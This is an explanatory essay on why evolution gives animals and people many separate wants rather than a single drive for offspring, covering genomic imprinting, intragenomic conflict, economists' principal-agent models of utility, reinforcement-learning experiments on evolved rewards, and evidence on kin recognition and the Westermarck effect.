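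This explains why selection might favour different levels of activity in the two copies, but not yet why one of them should fall completely silent. *Retrotransposon gag-like 1 (RTL1) and the molecular evolution of self-targeting imprinted microRNAs* describes a model that does. The fetus responds to the total amount of the gene's product,

X = x(m) + x(p),

where x(m) comes from the mother's copy and x(p) from the father's. Say that the best total is 6 units for the mother's copy and 10 for the father's, and that each copy starts by making 4. A variant that makes only 3 when it comes from a mother brings the total down to 7, and it spreads. A variant that makes 6 when it comes from a father then brings the total up to 9, and it spreads too. This continues until the mother's copy makes nothing. It can't go any lower, so the father's copy settles at 10. If the gene restrains growth, the same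 process silences the father's copy instead.

A single allele passes through mothers in some generations and fathers in others, so the most successful version is silent when it comes from a mother and active when it comes from a father. The two copies in a fetus can therefore have the same sequence and still be in conflict. Gardner thinks the conflict must be between pieces of DNA rather than between alleles, because the same allele can be on both sides.

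The standard evidence comes from mice. The copy of the gene Igf2 inherited from the father is active and makes a growth factor. The copy of another gene, Igf2r, inherited from the mother is active and makes a receptor that binds the growth factor and blocks it. *Cellular Functions of Genetically Imprinted Genes in Human and Mouse* reports that deleting the active copy of Igf2 stunts growth in the womb, while deleting the active copy of Igf2r causes overgrowth. The commentary *Fat dads must not be blamed for their children's health problems* reports that IGF2 also promotes fetal growth in humans, and that a neighbouring gene, H19, has the opposite imprint.

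*Mother and Offspring in Conflict* points out that this conflict can also occur in a mother's own mammary tissue, which contains genes from both her mother and her father. The father of her young has no genes in her body, so the conflict is not between him and the mother.

Some biologists explain imprinting differently. Wolf and Hager (2006), in *A Maternal–Offspring Coadaptation Theory for the Evolution of Genomic Imprinting*, argue that silencing the father's copy of a gene can benefit the offspring. The offspring then uses only the copy it shares with its mother, so its traits are more likely to fit hers. They think the conflict theory may not be able to explain the apparent excess of genes for which only the mother's copy is active. O'Brien and Wolf (2017), in *The coadaptation theory for genomic imprinting*, extend the idea to other relatives. Igf2 and Igf2r have effects in the directions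 that Haig's theory predicts, which is good evidence for it in this case, but different genes may have become imprinted for different reasons.

### The parliament of genes

Animals behave fairly coherently despite this potential for conflict, and the biologist Egbert Leigh suggested that a "parliament of genes" is the reason. A gene that gains by distorting the body's traits usually harms most of the others, because they depend on the same body to reproduce. A mutation in any of these thousands of other genes can spread if it suppresses the distortion. Leigh called the few genes that gain a "cabal" and the rest the "commonwealth."

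Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, worked out when this happens. In their basic model, a parent with one copy of a distorting gene passes it to a share (1 + t)/2 of its offspring, instead of the usual half, but the distortion reduces the parent's number of offspring by a fraction c. The gene spreads if

c < t(1 − c).

With t = 0.4, for example, the gene gets into 70 per cent of the offspring. If c is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.32, so the gene spreads even though its carriers lose a fifth of their offspring.

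If a mutation elsewhere in the genome switches the distorter off but lowers fitness by 0.05, this suppressor will spread, because the distorter lowers fitness by 0.2. The distorter then loses its advantage and disappears. A weaker distorter that lowered its carriers' fitness by only 0.03 would survive, because suppressing it would lower fitness by more than that, but it would also do little harm.

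Scott and West found that selection tends to make distorters stronger, up to a point, which makes them easier to suppress. When they simulated conflict across the whole genome, the majority of genes generally won, whatever the genome's size or the mutation rate. These model results depend on suppressors reducing fitness only slightly and on suitable mutations arising, but they give a good reason to expect organisms to be highly unified even though some of their genes are distorters.

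Some genes can spread at the expense of others without changing an animal's traits. In fruit flies, a gene called segregation distorter does this by damaging the development of sperm that don't carry it. If this lowers the fly's fertility, the distorter loses out along with the other genes, so it gains nothing from making the fly behave differently.

Midgley insisted that genes are essentially cooperative, and the idea of a "parliament of genes" largely supports her. However, the argument for that idea depends on counting what each gene gains and loses, which is the sort of reasoning she was attacking.

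### What can "aligned with one's genes" mean?

Most of a person's genes spread in the same two ways, through her own children and through her relatives, so what helps one gene spread usually helps the others. Inclusive fitness measures this shared benefit. If having a third child would raise a woman's inclusive fitness, we can reasonably say that her wish for one is aligned with her genes.

But this can't mean that she would raise the frequency of every allele she carries, since A can't become more common unless B or some other version becomes rarer. It also doesn't mean that she is doing what her genes want, because genes don't want anything.

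Whether a fetus's behaviour is aligned with its genes sometimes depends on which genes we mean. If the extra food leaves the fetus's later half-siblings with 0.3 fewer offspring, taking it is good for the gene copies from its father, bad for those from its mother and slightly good for most of its genes.

"Our genes" is just as ambiguous when it refers to several people. If two sisters want to marry the same man, each may be acting in line with her own inclusive fitness, but only one can marry him.

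## Why would selection give us many wants instead of one wish for offspring?

People want food, warmth, sex, company, respect and pleasant views, and they want most of these things without thinking about their descendants. Since most of a person's genes gain from the same things, we might expect selection to have given her only one wish, for as many surviving descendants as possible, and the intelligence to work out how to achieve it. She would then eat and get along with her in-laws only because doing so helped her have more descendants.

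An instruction to maximise fitness can't guide an animal's behaviour by itself, because it contains no rules for everyday choices, such as which berries to eat. Even an intelligent animal couldn't learn such rules by noticing which of its habits led to more surviving children, because no animal has enough children to learn from.

### Learning from one's own children

Suppose that fetching water from a spring instead of a nearby pond raises a child's chance of growing up from 50 per cent to 55 per cent. This is a large benefit, saving one child in twenty, but a woman would have to observe many births to detect it.

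By the usual standard in statistics, a study should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and only a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. To meet that standard, she would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

births under each option. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. The middle bracket reflects how much luck there is in whether a child survives, and the divisor is the square of the difference she is looking for. If the spring helped only half as much, she would need about four times as many births.

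A woman with eight children might use the spring for four of them and the pond for the other four. There is then a 42 per cent chance that more of the spring children survive, a 31 per cent chance that more of the pond children do, and a 27 per cent chance of a tie. She would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about three times for every four times she drew the right one, and she would have to wait about fifteen years for the result.

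Even the connection between sex and babies is hard to learn this way. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a successful birth. When a birth does follow, it comes about nine months later.

Selection avoids the problem because it acts on results across a whole population over many generations. Suppose a gene variant gives people a taste for cold, running water, which leads them to the spring, and their children survive 10 per cent more often than other children. If nothing else differs, the variant will spread from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 96 generations, or some 2,400 years. People will then like the water without anyone having to notice that the spring is better for children.

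Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, describes this as a small-sample problem. Bad luck would sometimes mislead someone who judged each option by the offspring it produced. Someone who judges by food can draw on evidence from many earlier lives about how food affects reproduction, and also gets feedback much sooner. Robson cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two feeding places that supplied food at different, unknown rates. The birds gave up some food early on to find out which place was better and ended within 5 per cent of the best possible result, which they could not have done if they had judged the places by how many chicks they raised.

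### Nature as principal, individual as agent

In economists' standard principal-agent model, one party (the principal) sets the incentives and another (the agent) makes the decisions. For example, a shop owner wants profit, but her manager knows the customers, so she has to choose a pay scheme that will lead him to use his knowledge in her interest. Robson takes up the economist Ken Binmore's suggestion that we can think of nature as the principal and the individual as the agent. Nature has an advantage over the shop owner because it can shape what the agent likes.

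Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, turn this into a formal model. They call it a metaphor for the long-run outcome of selection. "Nature" in the model chooses the best utility function directly, whereas real selection would arrive at it by trial and error. The utility that guides a choice need not be the same as the pleasure a person feels afterwards. The model has three steps:

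1. Nature observes a signal s about the state of the world and gives the individual a utility function U.
2. The individual observes a different signal t and takes the action x with the highest expected utility.
3. The true state, σ, determines the individual's fitness, y = φ(x, σ).

The signal s stands for facts that stayed the same over evolutionary time, such as fatty food being a good source of energy. The signal t stands for local facts, such as where the deer are this morning. Selection could fit people's tastes to s, because those whose tastes fitted it left more descendants, but it can't fit them to t, because the deer will have moved on long before any gene variant becomes more common.

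If the individual knew both s and t, the best utility function would be simply

U = y.

People are not born knowing how all their choices affect their fitness. If they were, a person who cared only about offspring would do whatever was best for her fitness, and any other want could only distract her. In Rayo and Robson's example, the fitness of a couple's children depends partly on how compatible the parents' immune systems are. Nobody is born knowing this, or with any direct information about a prospective partner's immune system. But partners with compatible immune systems seem to smell better, so a person who prefers partners whose smell she likes can choose well without knowing why.

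Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust a liking much more easily than it can produce people born knowing how the things they like affect reproduction. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the more successful level of liking, however complicated the effects of carrots are. For a person to be born understanding why carrots are good for her, her brain would need built-in knowledge of vitamin A, what it does in the body, and how this affects reproduction. Mutations would have to get all of this right by trial and error. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that basic grammar, some of which people do seem to know innately, would fit into a couple of dozen pages, while even our present rather rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would take thousands. Storing more knowledge could also require a larger brain, which uses more energy and makes childbirth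 more dangerous.

The opposite solution would be an automaton with a fixed response to every possible t. In the model this works perfectly, since U can be 1 for the right action in each situation and 0 for all others. But the list of situations would be immense, and it could not include situations that had never come up.

### How strong should a want be?

Rayo and Robson concentrate on the case in between, where the individual doesn't know s and the utility function can't vary with t. Under some conditions on how the state affects fitness, they prove that a utility function of the form

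U = y + α(x, s)

always leads to the best action, given everything that nature and the individual know between them. The extra term α attaches value directly to what the person does, such as eating or keeping away from snakes. They also prove that U = y is almost never good enough.

In their simplest example, fitness falls with the square of the distance between the action and the ideal action: y = −(x − σ)². Suppose x is how many metres a man keeps between himself and a snake. Staying too close is dangerous, and staying too far away means leaving good fruit on the tree. From the snakes he has met, he thinks 4 metres is ideal. The record of his ancestors points to 10 metres and is three times as precise as his own evidence. Anyone who had both pieces of information would weight them by their precision:

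3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 4 = 8.5 metres.

The man doesn't have the ancestral record, so if he cared only about fitness he would stand 4 metres away. Now give him a dislike of departing from 10 metres, so that his utility is

U = −(x − σ)² − 3(x − 10)².

He still believes that σ is about 4, but U is now highest at 8.5 metres. By his estimate, fear lowers his fitness, but it actually raises his expected fitness. So when someone seems to give up offspring to satisfy some other want, he may not be giving up any, at least in surroundings like those where the want evolved.

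The best strength for the want depends on whose information is better. The extra term would vanish if the man's own evidence were perfect, since he could then safely care only about fitness, and it would get all the weight if his evidence were worthless. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. She worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because she has to cross so many. There's rarely a good reason to walk up to a polar bear, and a long ancestral record backs the fear of large animals with fangs. But there are often good reasons to cross a river, and the hiker's own judgment of the current is a better guide than any inherited fear. The example illustrates the model but isn't evidence for it, because nobody measured how precise either source of information is.

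In the model, people also have a reason to care about what others do. If a neighbour has signals of her own, her choices reveal some of what she knows, so a person can do better if he has some liking for matching them. Rayo and Robson connect this to experiments on monkeys, which are not born afraid of snakes but readily learn the fear by watching a frightened monkey. It is much harder to teach them to fear flowers this way.

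The best utility function in this model still includes y, so strictly speaking the individual wants offspring as well as other things. But Rayo and Robson point out that y is a function of x and σ, so one can write the same utility function entirely in terms of actions and the state of the world. This model, like the earlier examples, therefore doesn't require the individual to represent fitness. A man who cares about snakes, fruit and the height of the tree can make the same choices as one who also thinks about his descendants. He still needs some sense of how good the outcomes are, and his other wants have to supply it.

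### Wants that correct mistakes

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, people misread some of their evidence, and wants make up for the errors. They prove that if a person judges correctly whenever she is torn between two options, it is best for her to value only the final outcome. If she misjudges those cases, selection can favour a liking or a dislike for one of the actions itself.

In one of their examples, a forager has found some food and must decide whether to eat it. He can see exactly what his chance of survival will be if he eats. That chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, since the food may be poor or a rival may be guarding it. If he goes without, his chance is always one third, but he doesn't know this. His guess about it is random, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

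If he cares only about surviving, he'll eat whenever his chance of surviving with the food exceeds his guess at his chance without it, and he'll survive 50 per cent of the time. The best correction is a liking for food worth one third as much to him as survival, which raises his survival rate to about 52.5 per cent. Someone who knew the true figure would survive 55.6 per cent of the time, so the liking recovers nearly half of what he loses through ignorance, even though he sometimes eats when he shouldn't.

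So a want needn't be strong just because its object matters for fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels write that people need no separate taste for courtship if they like sex and know that certain behaviour leads to it. But few people ever have good evidence that they should stop blinking for a minute, and the urge to blink soon becomes irresistible if they try.

They use the same reasoning to explain temptation. The location of game and the danger of hunting can change from year to year, and a hunter can learn about both. The risk of famine changes much more slowly, and he can learn little about it from a few good years. So his beliefs are a better guide to whether to go hunting than to whether to eat a steak in front of him. A very strong liking for steak would lead him to hunt when he shouldn't. He does better with a moderate liking and a discomfort at leaving a steak uneaten when he can see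 and smell it. This would explain why a person can leave cashews in the pantry all week but can't resist them on the coffee table.

The explanation is neat, but we can think of an error that almost any odd preference would correct. To test the theory properly, we would have to measure people's errors first and then predict their wants from them.

### Fruit, meat and sugar

These wants let a person choose sensibly by combining inherited values with what she can see for herself. Suppose that in an ancestral environment a portion of fruit added 0.03 units of fitness on average and a portion of meat added 0.10, and that selection produced people whose preferences for the two had the same proportions. These people know nothing about units of fitness, and their preferences would work just as well with strengths of 3 and 10.

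One morning a forager sees two possibilities. There is an 80 per cent chance that a nearby tree still has a fruit on it. There are also fresh tracks, which give her a 30 per cent chance of coming home with two portions of meat. The options score:

- Fruit: 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024
- Hunting: 0.3 × 2 × 0.10 = 0.06

She goes hunting. She estimated the 80 and 30 per cent herself from the tree and the tracks, and she inherited the 0.03 and 0.10. She needed both pairs of numbers to choose, but she never had to think about offspring. If the tracks were old and her chance of a kill fell below 12 per cent, she would go to the tree instead.

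Other wants can enter the same calculation. If the animal has horns and her fear of them counts for 0.04, hunting scores only 0.02, so she chooses the fruit. Adding a want doesn't require a new plan for every situation. Robson makes a similar point about foods. With 100 foods, storing the right choice for every possible pair would take 4,950 entries, but storing a value for each food would take only 100. He also compares wants to Deep Blue's scores for chess positions, which could come from an analysis of many complete games.

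Now suppose that a shop sells this forager's descendant four sweet snacks for almost nothing. She already eats too much, so each snack lowers her fitness by 0.01, but its felt worth to her is still 0.03. The four snacks therefore score 4 × 0.03 = 0.12, twice as much as the hunt, while their real effect on her fitness is −0.04. She hasn't miscalculated, and her taste for sweetness is the same as her ancestor's, but eating sweet things now lowers her fitness instead of raising it.

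An agent that cared only about offspring would lose interest in sugar as soon as somebody told it that eating more no longer helped it reproduce, so it would do better than we do today. It would have done much worse in the ancestral environment, where nobody could have given it that kind of information. A person with many wants can act well without understanding why, but her wants may stay wrong for a very long time after conditions change. Rayo and Robson accept this and write that the mechanism may no longer be the best one for fitness in modern conditions, above all because of contraception.

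### Rewards for opening boxes

Computer scientists reached a similar result by experiment. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. The programmer normally decides what earns a reward. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) examines which rewards emerge when they are chosen only for their effect on a separate measure of fitness. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes the main experiment in more detail.

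The simulated agents lived on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms, with a box in each of two corners. A closed box always contained food. When an agent opened a box, the box stayed half-open for one time step, during which the agent could eat, and then the food was gone. An open box had a one in ten chance of closing at each step. An agent's fitness was the number of meals it ate.

The boxes were in different corners in different lives, so each agent had to learn where they were. The researchers tried 54,000 sets of rewards, which depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether the boxes were open. In one version, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and there was food throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, a little like a childhood in which an animal can play but not yet reproduce.

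In both versions, the agents with the highest fitness had rewards that depended on the boxes as well as on eating. The table compares the best rewards overall with the best that depended only on eating.

| State of the agent | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: eating only | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: eating only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
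| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | 0.1 or 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When there was food throughout, a hungry agent received a positive reward just for opening a box. When food came only in the second half, the reward for opening a box was −0.01, compared with −0.05 for the alternatives. Before any food arrived, this difference was enough for the agents to learn the way to the boxes and how to open them. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning when the food arrived.

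The best agents also ran back and forth between the two boxes, while the others tended to wait beside one box for it to close. Running was better because a box took ten steps to close on average, and the trip to the other box usually took fewer. A stronger taste for boxes didn't always help. Some agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

This maps onto Rayo and Robson's model. Food came in boxes in every life, so the inherited rewards could reflect that, but the location of the boxes changed from life to life, so each agent had to learn it.

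In a second experiment, Singh, Lewis and Barto gave the agents food in one corner and water in another. Only eating added to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Every set of rewards that outperformed the best eating-only reward included a penalty for being thirsty. The penalty worked best at 0.04, and agents with a much larger one drank so often that they ate too little. So the agents did better with a separate want to avoid thirst, even though water added to fitness only by letting them eat.

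These experiments show that such wants can evolve for a good reason, but they don't show that human curiosity did. Singh and colleagues set the rate at which boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. They also let the rewards depend on the boxes, which made a taste for boxes possible. But they cite evidence that animals do have wants of this kind. Rhesus monkeys will work at mechanical puzzles for hours without any other reward, and rats will cross an electrified grid to explore somewhere new. Children start exploring so soon after birth that they've had little chance to learn that it leads to food.

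### Why a limited agent needs other goals

Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function as the one that gives an agent the highest expected fitness across the environments it may meet. A reward that simply copies fitness is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward can never do worse than copying fitness, and it sometimes does better.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that when an agent is limited in some way, a reward that differs from its designer's goal can serve that goal better. In their first experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors, and the designer's goal was for it to eat as many as possible. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. For each planning distance, they searched for the best reward, which could include a bonus for moves the bird hadn't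 made recently.

A bird that couldn't plan moved at random whatever its reward. A bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead could always see a way to the next worm, so a reward for worms alone was already the best possible. The bonus helped a great deal when a bird could plan, but fewer than eight steps ahead, because a bird that couldn't see a way to a worm kept looking in new places instead of wandering at random.

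In another experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but couldn't see a worm until it was on the same square. A bird moving at random ate about 60 worms in 10,000 steps, while a bird rewarded only for eating averaged about one worm in 116,000 steps. A bird with the best mixture of rewards ate about 745 in 10,000 steps, compared with 1,153 for a bird that could also remember where it had already looked. In that mixture, the bonus for variety had nearly seven times the weight of the reward for eating, even though the designers cared only about eating.

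Sorg and colleagues tested a want that helped with a different limitation. They built a world with a dark room in the middle, where the bird couldn't tell two squares apart. A bird rewarded only for worms kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because it expected to come out on the other side sooner or later. It ate about 138 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird also penalized for being in places where its predictions had failed took the long way round and ate about 895, close to the 903 from the best possible route that avoided the room.

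These results also support the economists' argument. An ideal agent can simply have its designer's goal, but an agent with poor foresight, poor eyesight or a poor model of the world often does better with different goals. People have all three limitations when it comes to their descendants. However, the results come from a handful of small artificial worlds, and Sorg and colleagues only conjecture that, in general, an unlimited agent would never benefit from different goals.

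### Does selection optimise?

All these models find the best utility function or reward, but we can't assume that evolution did. Rayo and Robson leave out the evolutionary process. Singh and colleagues had a computer try thousands of rewards and pick the best one, which is nothing like how animals inherit theirs.

Other researchers made the process more realistic. Barto (2010) reports a method that starts from random rewards and improves them in small steps, and it also found good rewards in the box world. This makes it more plausible that gradual change could produce them, although the method calculates which changes would help, while mutations are random. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), rewards become common only because agents that have them reproduce, with no one selecting the best ones. The simulated agents inherit their parents' rewards with random mutations,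 learn during their lives, have children if they can, and die of hunger or old age.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025) make a more basic objection in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, quoting the economist Herbert Simon's 1956 statement that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not in general optimise. An animal only has to be good enough to survive and reproduce, and many different animals meet that standard. Some traits also become common by chance, or persist because selection against them has weakened.

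This is a good reason not to assume that every want has a purpose, or that its strength is exactly right, but it is a weaker objection to the explanation of why there are many wants. That explanation requires only that people with a taste for food, a fear of snakes and so on left more descendants than people who tried to work everything out from a wish for offspring. Singh and colleagues say of their own work that some rewards must confer an advantage over others, but none has to be optimal. The models also strengthen the historical explanation that appetites came before planning, because they imply that there was little to gain from starting again with a single wish for offspring, even once people could understand what a descendant is.

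Hamidi and Deacon also doubt that wants add up to a single score, as they do in the fruit and meat example. Many bodily variables, such as temperature, have lethal limits, and no amount of food makes up for freezing to death. They suggest that the drives regulating these variables set conditions to meet rather than quantities to maximise. Suppose that foraging in the open carries a 2 per cent risk of death each day and staying at home carries none. An animal that has to gather as much food as it can while keeping its average daily risk at 1 per cent should forage on half the days. If it added up food and risk with fixed weights, it would prefer to forage every day or never, or else be indifferent. On this view, people's wants are even further from a single wish than the economists' models imply.

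Some theories derive reward from the body's need to stay within certain limits, but Hamidi and Deacon note that these theories still rely on evolution to explain the limits. They also discuss a more speculative possibility, that a process like natural selection operates on patterns of activity inside one brain. If so, some of the search for good rewards could take place within a lifetime.

One very general want, such as curiosity, may not be able to replace the whole collection. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) observes that nature sets no reward function, so evolution must have produced preferences of some kind. He then reviews attempts to give artificial agents one general-purpose reward and describes how they go wrong. For example, an agent rewarded for being able to reach many different situations by its own actions can earn plenty of reward by staying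 in a small area and switching between the situations available there. Belikov concludes that more capable systems may need several complementary objectives. That fits the view that general wants work best alongside specific ones, though his article proposes experiments to test this and doesn't report their results.

The economists' models also measure success by the individual's own offspring. In principle, this is easy to correct by replacing y with inclusive fitness. Suppose a portion of meat would add 0.03 to the fitness of a man who has just eaten, but 0.10 to that of his hungry sister. Giving it to her adds 1/2 × 0.10 = 0.05 to his inclusive fitness, more than the 0.03 he loses. He is no more likely to work this out than to calculate the value of a spring, but selection can make fondness for his sister one of his many wants.

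The assumption that all of an individual's genes benefit from the same wants is harder to correct. In a fetus, for example, the gene copies from the father and those from the mother can favour different levels of hunger, so no single level is best for both.

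## How do genes build wants, and what work do feelings do?

A girl's desire for her brother to do well often helps her genes spread. Selection can favour this desire only if genes can affect the growth of her brain so that the feeling attaches to the right boy. Genes can help to build cells on the tongue that respond to sugar, and connect them to much the same places in every child's brain. But her genome was complete at conception, and her idea of "my brother" forms years later, through experience, and may well use different brain cells from another child's. If she ever forms an idea of "my reproductive success", she does so later still.

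### Can a gene point to a concept?

Alex Turner, a researcher on AI alignment, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that this problem rules out a great many hard-wired values. He compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, she can't know which part of the network will come to stand for trees, so she can't write a program in advance that finds the AI's thoughts about trees and rewards them. Applied to the brain, the argument runs:

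1. A ready-made circuit can respond to a thought only if it connects to the brain cells that carry the thought.
2. Genes can specify that connection only if those cells are in a predictable place.
3. Learned concepts such as death, family and status don't form in a predictable place, at least not down to the individual cell.
4. Therefore genes can't wire up a circuit that responds to thoughts of death, family or status.

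The argument does not apply to the senses, because the nerve cells leading out of the eye are in a predictable place. Turner readily accepts that an inborn circuit could detect cute faces and produce a reward. A parent's tenderness could begin with such a circuit and then attach to a particular child through learning.

Step 3 is the most doubtful, since human brains are fairly similar and the concept of a person might usually form in about the same spot. Turner answers by pointing to people blind from birth, whose brains divide up the work very differently. A connection to the usual spot would miss the concept in their brains, yet they care about other people as much as anyone does. This is good evidence that genes don't rely on a fixed location, but they might have some other way of finding a concept. Turner first guessed that the chance of genes reaching several interesting mental events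 was under 4 per cent, then raised his guess to 8 after a conversation and lowered it to 3 after reading old criticisms of the idea of instinct.

One of his readers suggested imprinting as another way. A newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother. The inborn detector can be very crude because it only has to pick her out for a short period, until the duckling has learned to recognize her. Another reader pointed to signals from inside the body. Animals were regulating their food, water and temperature long before they had elaborate brains, so genes could connect a new learning system to the old regulators without having to locate the concept of food. If hunger is unpleasant and eating relieves it, a child will learn what food is and want it. Turner replied that he didn't see how this made love for one's family any easier to build, though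 he thought family was a fairly easy case because at least some relatives are usually within sight or hearing.

These suggestions may well be right, but in each of them genes supply a cue or a bodily signal and the rest is learned. Genes can't supply either one for fitness itself, because the body can't sense it.

### Aren't values heritable?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that this picture leaves too little to genes. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that is due to genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary. If r stands for how strongly the twins in a pair resemble each other, a rough formula is

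heritability = 2 × (r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins).

Suppose identical twins' answers to political questions correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4. The heritability is then 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4, which is about Miller's figure for political values. Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined 2,748 twin studies in *Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits based on fifty years of twin studies* (2015) and found an average heritability of 49 per cent across nearly 18,000 traits.

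Heritability doesn't tell us what genes have wired into a brain, though. Genes build two legs in almost everybody, but the number of legs has a heritability close to zero, because most people with fewer than two lost one through accident or illness. A value can also be quite heritable even if no brain circuit is devoted to it. Steven Byrnes, who writes about learning in the brain, replied to Miller with the example of Alice, whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. As a sheltered child she never hears any, but as an adult she meets more people, reads more books, and takes to the authoritarian ideas she finds. Genes would then account for more of the differences between people as they grew older. That is the usual finding for behavioural traits, and Miller had counted it against theories in which most values are learned.

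Byrnes also likes a particular brand of chocolate, a particular river and a particular neighbour, and could name thousands of others. People have roughly 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between brain cells, so there can't be a gene for each liking. Genes affect his sense of taste and his feeling for landscape, and an experience such as a first kiss by the river would explain the rest. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, said he expects genes to explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, and his claim is about how genes have this effect.

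Miller also objected that, by Turner's reasoning, no genome could build a heart or a spine either, since nothing scans the finished organ and copies its design back into the genes. This misses the difficulty, because a heart can grow without connecting to anything whose location depends on what the child has learned. Miller makes a stronger point when he says that animals reliably keep track of predators, mates and kin, so selection has evidently produced the necessary mechanisms somehow. Turner agrees, so the remaining question is which cues the mechanism for each want uses. For people, the best evidence concerns brothers and sisters.

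### How do people recognise a brother?

Under Hamilton's rule, helping someone benefits a person's genes if rb > c, but nobody can see r, the relatedness between the two people. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that the brain estimates r by computing a "kinship index" for each familiar person from cues that correlated with relatedness in ancestral families. A high index makes us more willing to help that person and more disgusted at the idea of sex with them. That disgust would have protected our ancestors' children from the harms of inbreeding.

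They predicted that children use two cues to recognize siblings. An older child can see her mother nursing and caring for a newborn, and among foragers a baby her mother nursed was almost certainly her sibling. A younger child can't have seen his older sister as a newborn, so he has to rely on a weaker cue, the number of years they lived together while he was growing up.

The researchers asked roughly 600 people about their families. To measure altruism, they asked how many favours people did for a sibling and whether they would donate a kidney to that sibling. To measure aversion to incest, they asked how disgusting people found the thought of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought it was for other siblings to have sex. Among people who hadn't seen the sibling as a newborn with their mother, those who had lived with the sibling longer showed more altruism and more aversion. Among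 people who had, both were high regardless of how long the two had lived together.

This is better evidence than a simple link between living together and affection, which has many possible explanations. Friendship formed over fifteen years in the same home doesn't usually make sex disgusting, and it wouldn't easily explain why the years matter to younger siblings but not to older ones. According to a statement from UC Santa Barbara, where part of the team worked, these feelings were not mainly due to teaching by parents or peers. But the study was a survey, and people may overestimate their willingness to donate a kidney. An elder sister may also be fond of a child simply because she had to look after him. Later surveys in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina again linked both cues to altruism, while seeing one's father with the newborn made no difference.

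People's objections to incest seem to depend on these cues rather than on their beliefs about who their relatives are. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis*, found that people who had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex objected more strongly to incest between siblings in general. The link remained when the two were not genetically related, as with step-siblings and adopted children. Once the researchers accounted for the years spent living together, beliefs about relatedness had no further effect.

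Suppose Maya is four when her parents adopt a baby. Maya knows he is adopted, but she sees her mother feed and carry him. If seeing this care sets her index for him at 1/2, she will be ready to give up 1 unit of benefit to give him 3, since 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1. His actual relatedness to her is about zero, so by Hamilton's rule her genes lose 1 and gain nothing when she helps him, though her affection for him is still real.

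If the index exists, a human brain does represent one quantity in Hamilton's rule, and uses it to control behaviour. The robot arm's controller couldn't do that for the seedlings, but it is still far from representing fitness. The survey doesn't fit very well with the sceptical view that Maya's brain only registers familiarity, because one glimpse of a mother with a newborn seems to have the same effect as many years under the same roof. The two cues are alike in that both used to indicate a sibling.

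### Raised together but not related

The Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck suggested in 1891 that people who grow up together in early childhood are usually not attracted to each other as adults. This is hard to test in ordinary families, because the children who grow up together are also siblings and are taught that incest is wrong. Two societies allow a better test because they raised unrelated children together and didn't forbid them to marry.

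In Israeli kibbutzim, children of about the same age used to live together in small groups, sleeping in a children's house instead of with their parents. In *Mate selection among second generation kibbutz adolescents and adults* (1971), Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people raised this way. Only 14 were between members of the same group, and none of those couples had been together throughout the first six years of life.

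Fourteen marriages within groups is a low number only if women had few possible husbands to choose from. Suppose a typical girl had 6 boys in her group and later chose at random among 300 possible husbands. We would then expect 2 per cent of marriages, or about 55, to be within groups, and 14 would be strikingly low. If she chose among 3,000, we would expect only 5 or 6, and 14 would be high. The true number of candidates is hard to estimate, because kibbutz members served in the army and met people from elsewhere, and women often married men a few years older. None of the 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together, which is stronger evidence, but 14 couples are too few to settle the matter.

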